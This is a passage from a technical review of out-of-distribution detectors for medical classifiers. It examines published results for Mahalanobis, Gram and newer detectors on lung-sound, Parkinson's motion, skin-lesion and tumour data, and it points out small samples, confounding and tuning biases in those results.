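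The ResNet-34 processes the spectrogram as an image, using 16 residual blocks. Each block adds its input to the output of two convolutions. Park and colleagues computed Mahalanobis scores from the outputs of residual blocks and, as with the skin model, applied the Gram detector to all hidden layers.

Both detectors discard absolute position. This matters little for skin lesions, but vertical position in a spectrogram represents pitch. Except near the edges, a pattern at 300 Hz produces nearly the same channel averages and Gram entries in a layer as the same pattern at 1,200 Hz. A detector could therefore miss a sound with a familiar shape at an unfamiliar pitch.

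A developer could keep the pitch information by averaging over time only. A layer with 64 channels and 28 rows would then have 1,792 features instead of 64, so estimating the covariance would require more data. Park and colleagues did not test this.

### Results on lung sounds

The table gives Park and colleagues' results for the model trained on ICBHI 2017, with standard deviations over five runs.

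| OOD test set | Mahalanobis, detection rate at 95% acceptance | Mahalanobis, AUROC | Gram, detection rate at 95% acceptance | Gram, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet | 97.96% ± 0.73 | 99.47% | 96.55% ± 1.67 | 99.18% |
| Stethoscope | 45.60% ± 4.95 | 86.27% | 41.77% ± 1.62 | 83.75% |

The Mahalanobis detector did slightly better on both sets, but its lead on Stethoscope is smaller than its own standard deviation. The Gram detector was clearly better on skin images from another dataset, so neither detector is consistently better on near-OOD data.

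The AudioSet result may depend more on how the sound was recorded than on the type of sound. Most YouTube videos contain sound that travelled through air, while a stethoscope picks up sound through the chest wall. If the detectors react to that difference, they would also reject coughs and wheezes recorded through air, which the AudioSet sample may include. A harder test would use unwanted sounds recorded with a stethoscope on the chest.

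According to the review *Deep learning-based lung sound analysis for intelligent stethoscope*, the 336 recordings in the Stethoscope set are three versions each of 112 original recordings, one per person. The versions are filtered to emphasise different body sounds. If the three versions of a recording tend to get similar scores, the Mahalanobis detection rate has a standard error of up to √(0.456 × 0.544/112), or 4.7 percentage points.

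The filters could also explain part of the detection rate. The dataset's paper, *A dataset of lung sounds recorded from the chest wall* (Fraiwan, Khassawneh and Ibnian, 2021), lists a bell filter for 20–200 Hz and a diaphragm filter for 100–500 Hz. After the bell filter, about 80% of a spectrogram's height would be nearly empty. A detector that caught every bell version and nothing else would have a detection rate of 33%. Separate rates for the three filters would show whether the detectors responded to the stethoscope or mainly to one filter setting.

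The detectors' misses matter because the classifier labeled only about seven of the 336 recordings correctly. The Mahalanobis detector accepted about 183 of the 336, so the classifier mislabeled at least 176 of the accepted recordings, unless the low accuracy comes from a mistake in matching the two datasets' labels.

An app could improve on these rates by averaging the scores of several breaths from the same session. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar recordings follow two Gaussian curves of equal width, an AUROC of 86.27% puts their means 1.55 standard deviations apart. The detection rate would then be 46%, almost exactly the measured rate. Averaging four independent scores would raise it to 93%, but breaths from one patient are not independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the rate would be only 62%. The developer would have to set a new threshold on averaged scores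 from held-out patients.

### Four devices in one training set

ICBHI 2017 contains 920 recordings from 126 patients at hospitals in Portugal and Greece. Staff recorded them with four devices, at sampling rates from 4,000 to 44,100 readings per second. The table shows each device's share of the clips and how much the score on its clips improved when Gairola and colleagues trained a separate copy of the network for that device.

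| Device | Share of clips | Improvement in score |
|---|---|---|
| AKG C417L microphone | 63% | 1.7% |
| WelchAllyn Meditron stethoscope | 21% | 1.6% |
| 3M Littmann 3200 stethoscope | 9% | 9.3% |
| 3M Littmann Classic II SE stethoscope | 7% | 8.6% |

The score is the average of sensitivity and specificity, where sensitivity counts an abnormal cycle as correct only if it got the right abnormal label. Before this extra training, the network was more accurate on abnormal sounds from devices with more training data. A classifier can evidently do poorly on a device that is rare in its training set.

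Some devices leave obvious artifacts in their recordings. For example, every clip from the Littmann 3200 had an empty band between 1,500 and 2,000 Hz. Heat maps suggested that the network was using such empty regions, so Gairola and colleagues cropped them out, which raised the score from 66.2% to about 66.7%.

A training set with several devices can also make a detector less sensitive to new ones. Suppose a feature measures the energy in that upper band. Its value is about 0 for the Littmann 3200, which supplied 9% of the clips, and about 1 for the other devices, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group. Across all clips, its mean is 0.91 and its variance is 0.092. An ordinary Littmann clip then adds 0.91²/0.092 = 9.0 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. A clip from a new device with a value of 0.5, far from every training clip, adds only 0.41²/0.092 = 1.8.

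The Gram detector has the same weakness. If the training values of a Gram entry cluster around 0 and 1, its stored range covers everything in between, so a value of 0.5 adds nothing to the deviation.

This may have affected the Stethoscope test. Park and colleagues describe the set's device as a 3M Littmann electronic stethoscope, and ICBHI includes recordings from one, the Littmann 3200. The "new" device may therefore have been the same as one in the training data, or very similar. A detection rate below 50% would then be less surprising, but we could infer little from it about detecting recordings from a phone microphone or another maker's stethoscope.

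One possible remedy is to compute a separate mean for each combination of device and class, and to compute the covariance from each clip's deviation from its own group's mean. In the example, the new device's value of 0.5 would then add 0.5²/0.01 = 25 to the squared distance, while an ordinary Littmann clip would add almost nothing. But some groups would be very small. The Classic II supplied about 480 clips, and only about 35 would contain both crackles and wheezes if every device had the same mix of classes. Pooling the covariance over all groups would help, but a mean computed from 35 clips would still be rough.

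Each copy of the network would need its own detector, because each copy computes different features. A recording from a fifth device has no copy of its own. Park and colleagues probably avoided these problems, since the training they describe (200 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001) matches the stage before Gairola and colleagues made the copies.

### Few patients, many clips

The 126 patients supplied 6,898 breathing cycles, or about 55 each. A random split of the cycles would put nearly every patient in both the training and the test data. *An Ensemble of Deep Learning Frameworks Applied For Predicting Respiratory Anomalies* (2022) notes that some published systems split ICBHI this way. Gairola and colleagues split the data by patient instead.

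Park and colleagues report a higher accuracy than that separation would suggest. They give 78.50% for the four-class model, while Gairola and colleagues' sensitivity and specificity on an 80/20 split correspond to an accuracy of about 67% to 69% if the test clips had the same mix of classes as the whole dataset. Park and colleagues may have tested the ready-made model on some of the clips it was trained on. They may also have scored only whether the model told normal sounds from abnormal ones, for which Gairola and colleagues' best figures correspond to about 77%. Results on this dataset also vary with the split, so the test patients may by chance have been easier to classify.

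If the first explanation is right, the detection thresholds were probably too low, and the lung-sound detection rates are too high. The error could be large for Stethoscope, where the scores overlap heavily with those of ordinary lung sounds, but would be small for AudioSet if its scores lie far above the threshold.

Keeping patients separate still leaves few people for setting a threshold. A fifth of the patients is about 25 people with roughly 1,380 clips, so a detector that accepts 95% raises 69 false alarms. Two patients with unusual breathing could account for all of them, and the overall acceptance rate would still be 95% even though the detector almost never worked for those two. The five runs behind the table do not measure this uncertainty, because the lung network stayed the same and Park and colleagues computed the Gram totals on random samples of the dataset.

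*Evaluating few-shot prompting for spectrogram-based lung sound classification* reports that ICBHI includes 49 children, 54 people aged 65 or over and only 22 adults in between. A detector fitted to ICBHI may therefore give high scores to ordinary breathing from working-age adults, who are likely users of a health app. A developer can check this by counting false alarms by age group, although 22 people are too few for a precise answer.

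### Newer lung-sound datasets

Classifiers trained on ICBHI still mislabel many of the respiratory cycles in ICBHI itself. *Clinically Informed Acoustic-Aware Attribute Modeling for Respiratory Sound Classification* (2026) reports a best four-class score of 65.30% with a sensitivity of 50.35%, so about half of the abnormal cycles get a wrong label. An OOD detector is not designed to catch these errors, because the cycles come from the same dataset as the training data.

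Results get worse on other datasets. *Quality Adaptive Angular Margin Learning for Respiratory Sound Classification* (2026) compares four earlier ICBHI-trained models on SPRSound, a collection of children's lung sounds. Their scores fell from 61.7–63.5% to 51.0–56.3%. One model, SG-SCL, kept its specificity at about 80%, but its sensitivity fell from 43.55% to 22.62%. This failure is especially bad for a screening app, because the model mislabels most abnormal sounds while healthy patients notice no difference.

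SPRSound's patients, recording device and hospital all differ from ICBHI's, so it is unclear from the drop in score which difference matters most. *Improving Deep Learning-based Respiratory Sound Analysis with Frequency Selection and Attention Mechanism* (2025) describes the 2022 edition of SPRSound as 2,683 recordings from 292 children aged 0.2 to 16.2, made with a digital stethoscope at 8,000 readings per second.

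Papers in this literature often use "out-of-distribution" when testing a classifier's accuracy on new data rather than testing a detector. *Meta-Ensemble Learning with Diverse Data Splits for Improved Respiratory Sound Classification* (2026) uses the term this way for SPRSound and a set of recordings from Korean children. Its results cannot confirm or contradict Park and colleagues' detection rates, but the datasets would make good tests for a detector.

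SPRSound could also provide an open-set test. *Meta-Ensemble Learning* merges SPRSound's seven sound classes into ICBHI's four, for example by counting stridor, a harsh sound from the upper airway, as a wheeze. A developer could instead keep stridor separate and measure how often the detector flags it. This test would be harder and more clinically relevant than one that uses laughter from YouTube.

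*StethoLM* (2026), a language model for heart and lung sounds, uses other datasets that would suit such tests. One contains sneezes, sniffles and throat-clearing. Another has 4,430 heart recordings from 1,072 people, which would simulate a user placing the stethoscope over the heart instead of the lungs. It is hard to predict how a detector would score these recordings, because the lung model's band-pass filter removes part of the heartbeat and the scaling step then amplifies the rest.

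### The Parkinson's network

The mPower study used smartphones to record voice, finger tapping, walking and rest. *Wearable Sensor-Based Assessments for Remotely Screening Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease* notes that participants used only iPhones, took part remotely and reported their own diagnoses. Android recordings therefore fall outside the training data of a model trained on mPower, and some of the training labels may be wrong.

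Park and colleagues used the resting recordings, which are useful because Parkinson's disease often causes a tremor when the limb is relaxed. Each recording is a table with three rows, one for each accelerometer axis, and one column for each time step.

The network comes from *Deep Learning Identifies Digital Biomarkers for Self-Reported Parkinson's Disease* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020). Zhang's team trained it on three-dimensional recordings and altered copies of them, and it separated people with and without the disease with an AUROC of 87%. It is probably best to fit a detector on the original recordings alone, since the altered copies could widen the Gram ranges.

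Each filter in the first convolution layer covers a few consecutive moments on all three axes. For a single axis, its output at time t is

y(t) = w_1x(t) + w_2x(t + 1) + … + w_Kx(t + K − 1) + b

where x is the acceleration, w_1 to w_K are the filter's weights and b is a constant. Later layers do the same with the previous layer's channels, so they respond to longer patterns.

Park and colleagues computed a Mahalanobis score at the end of each convolution layer, because this network has no residual or dense blocks. They did not say whether they took the features before or after the ReLU, a choice that can make a large difference. The table shows a filter with weights of −1 and 1 and b = 0, which computes the change from one reading to the next.

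| Readings | Filter output | Average before ReLU | Average after ReLU | Gram entry after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0, 2, 0, −2, 0 | 2, −2, −2, 2 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

The first layer's positive and negative outputs cancel when averaged before the ReLU, so the average is the same for a still phone and a shaking one. It depends almost entirely on the average acceleration, which reflects gravity and how the person holds the phone. The ReLU sets negative outputs to zero, so the average after it doubles when the shaking doubles.

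In the first layer, each diagonal entry of the order-1 Gram matrix roughly measures the strength of movement in the frequency band its filter passes. When the amplitude of the shaking doubles, the entry quadruples, and so does the variance of the readings. The first layer of the Gram detector is therefore close to a set of variance checks.

### Results on motion data

Park and colleagues obtained their best detection results with the Parkinson's model.

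| OOD test set | Mahalanobis, detection rate at 95% acceptance | Mahalanobis, AUROC | Gram, detection rate at 95% acceptance | Gram, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MotionSense | 100.00% ± 0.00 | 99.86% | 100.00% ± 0.00 | 99.94% |
| MHEALTH | 100.00% ± 0.00 | 100.00% | 100.00% ± 0.00 | 99.99% |
| Kaggle Parkinson's | 98.00% ± 2.45 | 99.89% | 98.96% ± 0.00 | 99.96% |

Park and colleagues report that both detectors caught the Kaggle Parkinson's set almost completely, yet they group it with ISIC 2017 and Stethoscope as sets that are close to the training data and hard to detect. The people in this set imitate patients, so the task is close to the original one, but the signals are evidently easy to tell apart.

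The perfect scores may come from very few recordings. If the team scored one recording for each of MHEALTH's 10 participants, as the classifier's accuracy suggests, a detector that catches 74% of such recordings would still have a 5% chance of catching all ten. With one recording for each of MotionSense's 24 participants, a detector that catches 88% would have the same chance of catching them all.

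The Kaggle figures also suggest small samples. A rate of 98.96% would result from 95 of 96 recordings. A mean of 98.00% with a standard deviation of 2.45 would fit five runs of 20 recordings, two of which each missed one recording. Other counts could also produce these figures, but a difference of one percentage point between the detectors probably amounts to one or two recordings.

### Whether a variance check would do as well

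Walking and cycling move a phone far more than resting does. A tremor that swings the acceleration by 0.02 g either way, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, has a variance of 0.02²/2 = 0.0002. Walking that swings it by 0.3 g has a variance of 0.045, which is 225 times as large. These amplitudes are only examples, but a developer would not need a neural network to detect a difference this large.

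The datasets may also differ in units and sampling rate. Some sensors record acceleration in g and others in metres per second squared, and the same motion gives readings 9.81 times larger in the second unit, with 96 times the variance. If a network trained on 100 readings per second receives 50 per second, each cycle of a five-cycle-per-second tremor takes up half as many readings, so the tremor resembles one of ten cycles per second. Park and colleagues do not report the units or sampling rates of the motion datasets, or whether they converted them.

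A threshold on the variance of the raw signal would therefore probably have matched both detectors, though this has not been established. Movement alone may not explain the detectors' results, because MotionSense and MHEALTH also include sitting and standing. If the test included those recordings, the detectors must also have picked up another difference, such as the unit, sampling rate or way of carrying the sensor.

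Research on industrial machines gives some support for trying simple checks first. Goodarzi, Schauer and Schütze (2025), in *Robust Distribution-Aware Ensemble Learning for Multi-Sensor Systems*, tested OOD detectors on vibration, pressure and other signals from five public datasets. One of their detectors computes the mean, variance, skewness (asymmetry) and kurtosis (how heavy the extremes are) of each raw signal, without using the neural network. Its score is the distance to the most similar training example.

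On average, this simple detector beat every detector that used a single network, including a Mahalanobis detector. But on some datasets it accepted most of the shifted signals. When Goodarzi and colleagues combined the scores of several networks, most of the network-based detectors outperformed it. Their Mahalanobis detector used only the last hidden layer, which has worked badly elsewhere, so Park and colleagues' five-layer version might have done better.

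A developer could settle the question for the Parkinson's model by scoring three sets of recordings with the Mahalanobis detector, the Gram detector and a variance check, with all thresholds set from the same held-out mPower recordings.

| Recordings | Main difference from the training data |
|---|---|
| Walking recordings from mPower | Activity |
| Sitting and standing from MotionSense, converted to mPower's units and sampling rate | Phone, way of carrying it, and people |
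| Resting recordings from mPower with altered units or sampling rate | Format |

If the variance check catches as many of the walking recordings as the detectors, the detectors add nothing for that kind of error. If the detectors catch the converted sitting recordings but the variance check misses them, the detectors respond to more than the strength of movement. The third set would show how much a difference in format alone can contribute to detection.

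Before running the first test, the developer should confirm that the network was trained only on data recorded at rest, because walking would not be out-of-distribution for a network also trained on it. The network won a competition on mPower data, and *Crowdsourcing digital health measures to predict Parkinson’s disease severity*, the report on that competition, describes applying the submitted models to walking tests.

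Testing a detector on real patients would be more relevant to a clinic than testing it on imitated tremor. WATCH-PD, a study of early-stage Parkinson's disease, used a different platform and protocol from mPower. If its accelerometer recordings are compatible with the network, they would show whether a detector rejects real patients because of the recording equipment.

If a detector's score rises mainly with the strength of movement, it can also cause harmful false alarms, because the resting recordings with the highest scores will tend to come from people with the strongest tremor. If 5% of the recordings in a dataset show severe tremor, the detector could accept 95% of all recordings and still reject every severe case. A developer can check for this by comparing false-alarm rates between people with mild and severe symptoms.

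### Recognising the person instead of the disease

A model can also perform well on mPower data by recognising its participants. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues call this identity confounding in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (2019). It arises when recordings from the same person appear in both the training and the test data. If a model learns to link a person's voice with Parkinson's disease, it can classify that person's test recordings correctly without detecting any signs of the disease.

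To measure the effect, Chaibub Neto and colleagues shuffled the diagnoses between people, giving all of one person's recordings the same new label. The labels no longer depended on the disease, so a model that recognised only disease should have an AUROC of about 50%. The researchers split the recordings at random, trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on the shuffled labels, and repeated this 1,000 times.

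For voice recordings from 22 people with at least 100 recordings each, models trained on shuffled diagnoses had AUROCs centred on 95%. The model trained on the true diagnoses did no better, so it had learned to identify the speakers but little or nothing about the disease. Finger-tapping data from 22 people also showed identity confounding, but the model trained on the true diagnoses did better than nearly all those trained on shuffled ones, so it had also learned something about the disease.

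The effect was weaker with more people, because it is harder to recognise one of 240 speakers than one of 22. Chaibub Neto and colleagues did not test the resting recordings that Park and colleagues used, but movement can also identify people. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, a study of children with and without autism, classifiers recognised every child from movement data when the training and test sets both contained recordings from the same child.

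Another finding from the mPower competition is that the ten best models' predictions of disease status did not differ significantly between patients on and off medication, although medication often reduces symptoms. This is compatible with the models relying on stable personal traits, but they may also have used signs of the disease that medication does not change.

Identity confounding can affect a detector even if the classifier's accuracy is real. A training participant with unusual hand movements can widen the Gram detector's ranges, as an odd training photograph can, so the detector does not flag that person's held-out recordings. A new patient whose movements are unusual in another way could still fall outside the ranges, but a test limited to people in the training data would not include such a patient.

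mPower has about 3,100 participants, so any one of them should have little influence on the Mahalanobis detector's means and covariance. The lung model is more vulnerable because its dataset, with 126 patients and about 55 clips each, resembles the smaller groups in Chaibub Neto and colleagues' tests. Their shuffling method does not apply directly to ICBHI, where one patient can have both normal and abnormal cycles.

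A developer can still measure the effect on a detector directly. They set the threshold on held-out recordings from people in the training data, then check how often the detector rejects recordings from people who are not in it. If it rejects 5% of recordings from the first group and 12% from the second, the expected rejection rate for new patients is 12%.

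## Choosing between the two detectors and newer ones

Which detector works better depends on the kind of input. Park and colleagues' Gram detector caught more dermatoscope images from another dataset, while their Mahalanobis detector caught more everyday photographs and slightly more unfamiliar lung sounds. Newer detectors score inputs in other ways, and several studies have compared many of them on the same medical data.

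### Other ways to score an input

A nearest-neighbour detector stores the features of every training example and scores a new input by its distance to the closest ones, for instance the average over the closest five. It can therefore flag recordings from a new stethoscope when their features fall between those of the training devices, which a Mahalanobis or Gram detector may miss. However, ordinary distance ignores how much each feature normally varies, so the detector can miss a small deviation in a feature that is almost constant in training.

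ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines features with outputs. It builds on a simpler score called Residual, which keeps only the directions in which the training features vary least and measures the length r of the input's features in those directions. ViM adds the energy score E. In the notation used here, it ranks inputs by

s(x) = α · r(x) + E(x)

where the constant α puts r on the same scale as the logits. An input can get a high score because its features break the usual pattern or because all its logits are low.

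An ensemble averages the probabilities from several copies of the classifier, trained from different random starting weights, and flags an input if the highest average is low. Hong and colleagues argue that such methods measure uncertainty rather than unfamiliarity. The copies may all agree that a face is a vascular lesion, even though they may disagree about an ordinary mole that looks like a melanoma.

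A reconstruction model is a separate network that learns to reproduce in-distribution inputs. Its score is the average squared difference between an input and the network's copy, which should be larger for unfamiliar inputs. The method doesn't need access to the classifier, so an outside auditor with suitable training images could use it, but it can be slow. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a diffusion model, which adds noise to an image and then removes it. It was much slower than detectors that use the classifier's features.

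A developer can also compute a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance on features from a large pretrained model instead of the classifier's own. This too works without access to the classifier, but the score doesn't depend on what the classifier computes, so it may flag differences that don't affect the diagnosis. Such detectors are also hard to test fairly. Anthony and colleagues excluded them from their comparison because the pretraining data probably included the public test images or very similar ones.

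### OpenMIBOOD

Gutbrod and colleagues ran 24 post-hoc detectors on three medical classifiers. The first detects dividing cells in tissue slides, the second identifies the instrument in videos of gallbladder surgery, and the third distinguishes Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing on brain MRI. The near-OOD inputs were slides of other cancers, videos of other operations and instruments, and brain scans that showed strokes or tumours or used a different imaging method. The table shows AUROCs on these inputs for eight of the detectors.

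| Detector | Tissue | Surgery | Brain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers with fitted weights | 91.84% | 97.11% | 99.46% | 96.14% |
| ViM | 62.67% | 81.14% | 98.40% | 80.74% |
| Residual | 65.78% | 76.99% | 96.70% | 79.82% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 63.21% | 76.48% | 96.15% | 78.61% |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.63% | 55.44% | 97.66% | 71.58% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 52.23% | 67.73% | 71.69% | 63.88% |
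| Highest softmax probability | 55.90% | 50.16% | 53.50% | 53.19% |
| Energy | 56.85% | 40.18% | 49.39% | 48.81% |

The two versions of the Mahalanobis detector ranked first and fourth of the 24. Gutbrod and colleagues did not test a Gram detector. The one- or two-point differences among ViM, Residual and the last-layer Mahalanobis detector may be due to chance, because the in-distribution test images came from only five slides in the tissue benchmark and one operation in the surgery benchmark.

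Softmax and energy scores did badly because the classifiers were often more confident on unfamiliar images. When the surgery classifier predicted "grasper", its average probability was 79% on the kind of video it was trained on and 94% on robotic surgery in pigs, which uses different instruments.

The first-placed detector's 15-point lead is probably overstated, because Gutbrod and colleagues fitted its layer weights on OOD data. They warn that its results may be misleading, and *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) repeats the warning. The fitting and test images were different but came from the same datasets. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) explains that this separation is not enough, because weights that recognise one particular dataset work just as well on the half not used for fitting. When that study left whole OOD datasets out of the fit,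 it found that recognising the dataset accounted for most of the performance reported in the usual tests. Choosing a single constant on a validation dataset did not inflate performance in this way.

Even so, the additional layers seem to help. Gutbrod and colleagues describe tuning the detector on near-OOD images only, yet it also had an AUROC of 98.50% on the surgery benchmark's far-OOD images, which show bowel polyps and eye operations. The last hidden layer alone had an AUROC of 51.47% on those images. On surgical smoke, which was also missing from the tuning data, the detector's AUROC was only 65.05%.

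The detector mostly responded to differences in how the images were made. It separated tissue almost perfectly when the cancer, species, scanner and hospital all differed, but did much worse when only the cancer differed, which is closer to the problem of an unknown diagnosis.

Far-OOD images were sometimes harder to detect than near-OOD ones. On the surgery benchmark, ViM's AUROC was 81.14% for near-OOD images but only 55.34% for far-OOD ones. The classifier has a "no instrument" class, and most of the polyp images contain no instrument, so it may be correct to treat them as ordinary frames of that class. A developer should therefore check whether unrelated images could fit one of the classifier's classes.

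### Whether rankings from everyday photographs carry over

Gutbrod and colleagues compared their rankings with ImageNet results from the OpenOOD benchmark. Feature-based detectors tended to do better on medical images, while those based on probabilities or logits did better on everyday photographs. ViM came closest to doing well on both, with average AUROCs of 80.74% on the medical benchmarks and 72.08% on ImageNet.

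They suggest that medical datasets have less varied images and fewer classes, which may keep the features of familiar images closer together. Pixel brightness had a standard deviation of about 0.15 in the tissue and surgery images and 0.23 in ImageNet. They did not test this explanation, which would require changing the number of classes or the variety of images while keeping everything else fixed.

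Newer results on everyday photographs do not show the same contrast. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) compared 21 post-hoc detectors on a difficult set of images taken from ImageNet's own validation data. For every network, a detector from the Mahalanobis family was the best or within 2.3 percentage points of the best. No combination of network and detector caught more than 35.6% of the OOD images when set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, so even the top-ranked detectors missed most of the OOD images.

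Rankings also change between medical datasets. *MaRS* (2026) reports that ViM did poorly on tissue images and X-rays but came second on HAM10000, where moles and other pigment-cell lesions served as the OOD images. Developers can use a general ranking to decide which detectors to try, but they need to test those detectors on their own model to choose between them.

### Both detectors on the same skin images

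Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detectors, including Mahalanobis and Gram, on networks trained to separate malignant from benign skin lesions. The training images had no ink, rulers or colour charts (small coloured patches that some clinics put next to a lesion). The OOD images contained ink or a chart covering less than 10% of the picture. The table shows AUROCs for six of the detectors, averaged over 25 networks. In the table, "lesion-like" colours are red, orange and yellow.

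| Detector | Green, purple or black ink | Lesion-like charts | Charts in other colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 63.6% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| Gram | 72.7% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 70.1% | 91.3% | 90.6% |
| ViM | 74.5% | 65.2% | 64.0% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 72.4% | 61.2% | 59.2% |
| Highest softmax probability | 68.7% | 57.5% | 55.4% |

The Mahalanobis detector was far better than the Gram detector on colour charts but nine points worse on ink. The comparison is biased towards the Mahalanobis detector because Anthony and colleagues chose each detector's settings by its performance on the OOD test images, and they had 66 layers to choose from for the Mahalanobis detector but only three sets of powers for the Gram detector. The figures are therefore upper limits for both detectors, and the Mahalanobis figures probably overstate performance in a clinic by more.

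Most detectors did worse on artifacts that differed in colour from the lesions, although such artifacts look more out of place to a person. Detectors based on inner features lost 7.1 points on average, compared with 1.5 for those based mainly on the output. A diffusion model was the only detector with no loss in any of the skin tests.

Anthony and colleagues suggest that colour changes shift the features along directions in which they already vary a lot in training, and the Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to those directions. They found a moderate correlation (0.47) between a direction's variance and how well it separated the two groups of ink colours, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

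The weakness matters because purple was the most common ink colour in the dataset, and the classifier was 20 percentage points less accurate on images with purple ink than on ordinary ones. A clinic worried about ink could add images with ink marks to the training set or ask staff to photograph lesions before marking them, instead of relying on a detector.

### COMBOOD

*COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) combines a nearest-neighbour distance with a Mahalanobis distance, using different features for each. The combination is meant to keep the Mahalanobis detector's strength on far-OOD inputs and improve on its weakness with near-OOD ones.

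The nearest-neighbour part uses the features of the last hidden layer, divided by the length of the feature vector. The Mahalanobis part uses only two numbers per activation layer, the smallest and largest values entering it. It compares them with a single mean and covariance for the whole training set, with 1 added to each variance. This part also recovers some information about the size of the responses, which the first part loses when it divides by the length. The final score is

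familiarity(x) = −√n · log k(x) − ½ d(x) − constant

where n is the number of features, k is the nearest-neighbour distance and d is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The constant is the same for every input, so it does not affect the ranking.

The formula has no adjustable weights, but its two parts may not affect the score equally. With 512 features, doubling the neighbour distance lowers the score by 15.7, the same as adding about 31 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. An input with an extreme response in one layer can therefore get a very low score even if its nearest neighbours are close.

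Rajasekaran and colleagues report that COMBOOD beat the Mahalanobis and Gram detectors in every test and the nearest-neighbour detector in most. COMBOOD's lead could be small, as in near-OOD tests on a CIFAR-10 network, where its average AUROC was 91.13% and the next-best detector's was 90.64%.

The comparison with the Gram detector followed OpenOOD. If OpenOOD's version of the detector departs from the published method, as pytorch-ood's seems to, the results are weak evidence against the original method.

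Rajasekaran and colleagues tested everyday photographs, handwritten digits and documents, but no medical data. The Mahalanobis part of their method might suit small medical datasets because it needs few features. The lung model, a ResNet-34, has 33 activation layers, which would give 66 features and a covariance matrix with only 2,211 distinct entries. No one has tested whether those features can distinguish one stethoscope from another.

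### Opposite results on tissue and DNA

Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about the Mahalanobis distance. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) looked for signs of drug damage in tissue slides. Its own Mahalanobis variant missed 0.20% of anomalies, while six other scores missed 2.43% to 4.55%. All had similarly low false-alarm rates on healthy tissue.

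However, the variant mislabelled 29.70% of the anomalies of known types, compared with 4.56% for the softmax score. It confused few of these with other known types, so it apparently labelled most of them unknown. This may be acceptable if a pathologist reviews every anomaly, but not if the software has to identify the type of damage.

In *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026) worked with DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on DNA that differs between tumour types. They trained one classifier on sarcomas (tumours of soft tissue and bone) and another on brain tumours, then tested each classifier with the other's dataset as OOD data. The table shows results for the sarcoma classifier, with 500 features per sample.

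| Detector | What it measures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional subspaces | How poorly the features align with the main direction of any class | 97.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | Average distance to the five nearest training samples | 97.4% |
| Ridge regression | Error when a linear model reconstructs the features | 93.1% |
| Sum of squared distances | Ordinary distance from the overall mean | 90.5% |
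| Mahalanobis | Distance that takes account of the features' spread and correlation | 60.7% |

The features contained the necessary information, because even the ordinary distance from one overall mean gave an AUROC of 90.5%. The Mahalanobis detector most likely failed because of its covariance estimate. The classifier had 832 training samples in 65 classes, or about 13 per class, which is far too few to estimate a separate covariance matrix of 500 features for each class. Even a single matrix shared by all classes would need shrinkage.

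The detector also gave many brain tumours unusually low scores. It caught 52.7% of them at a threshold that accepts 95% of sarcomas, but its AUROC was 60.7%, so the brain tumours it missed must typically have scored lower than about four in five sarcomas. Feature vectors with small norms could explain this, as they do on some ImageNet networks. Normalising the features and applying shrinkage would test both explanations.

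Alom and colleagues chose the number of features and DNA sites using the OOD results of three other detectors, which may have put the Mahalanobis detector at a further disadvantage. The two datasets also came from different measuring chips, so a detector could have separated them by chip instead of by tumour. But the subspace detector gave low scores to 72 samples from the brain dataset whose tumour types appear in both datasets, so the chip is unlikely to explain its success. The subspace detector also detected 93.5% of 33 clinical samples of tumour types outside the training data.

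### Why published results on the Mahalanobis score conflict

The table lists AUROCs for the Mahalanobis score from five studies.

| Study | Layers | OOD data used for tuning | OOD inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Several, weighted | Images from the test source | House numbers | 99.1% |
| Anthony and colleagues | Best single layer | The test images | Small colour charts on skin | 95.4–96.7% |
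| Roy and colleagues | Last hidden layer | None | Unseen skin conditions | 68.1% |
| Alom and colleagues | One late layer | For feature and site numbers only | Brain tumours | 60.7% |
| Anthony and Kamnitsas | Last hidden layer | None | Pacemakers on X-rays | 57.1% |

The two studies with the highest AUROCs used OOD data to choose or weight layers, while the others used a single late layer. But the studies also differ in their networks, training data and OOD inputs, so the table alone cannot show which difference matters most. Comparisons that change only one factor are more informative.

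A study's conclusion can depend on which layer the detector uses. Anthony and colleagues found that red ink was easier to detect than purple or black ink at most layers of a ResNet18, but at some layers it was no easier. A study that tested only one of those layers would have found no colour effect.

The kind of shift can matter as much. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, the Mahalanobis score did well on several kinds of altered brain recordings but worse than chance after a high-pass filter, which removes slow waves. One possible reason is that the filter removed much of the signal, which would make the network's responses weaker and closer to average.

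Detector rankings also depend on the network. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) compared detectors on several ImageNet classifiers, using the same set of OOD photographs. On a classifier based on DINOv2, a large pretrained model, ViM caught 64.8% of the photographs at 95% acceptance, while the relative Mahalanobis score caught 42.3%. On a classifier based on CLIP, ViM caught 45.1% and the relative Mahalanobis score caught 55.4%.

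### Matching a detector to a model

The choice depends first on whether the developer can read the classifier's inner layers. A developer who cannot has to use a reconstruction model or a distance computed on pretrained features. Only the Mahalanobis detector's optional input perturbation needs gradients.

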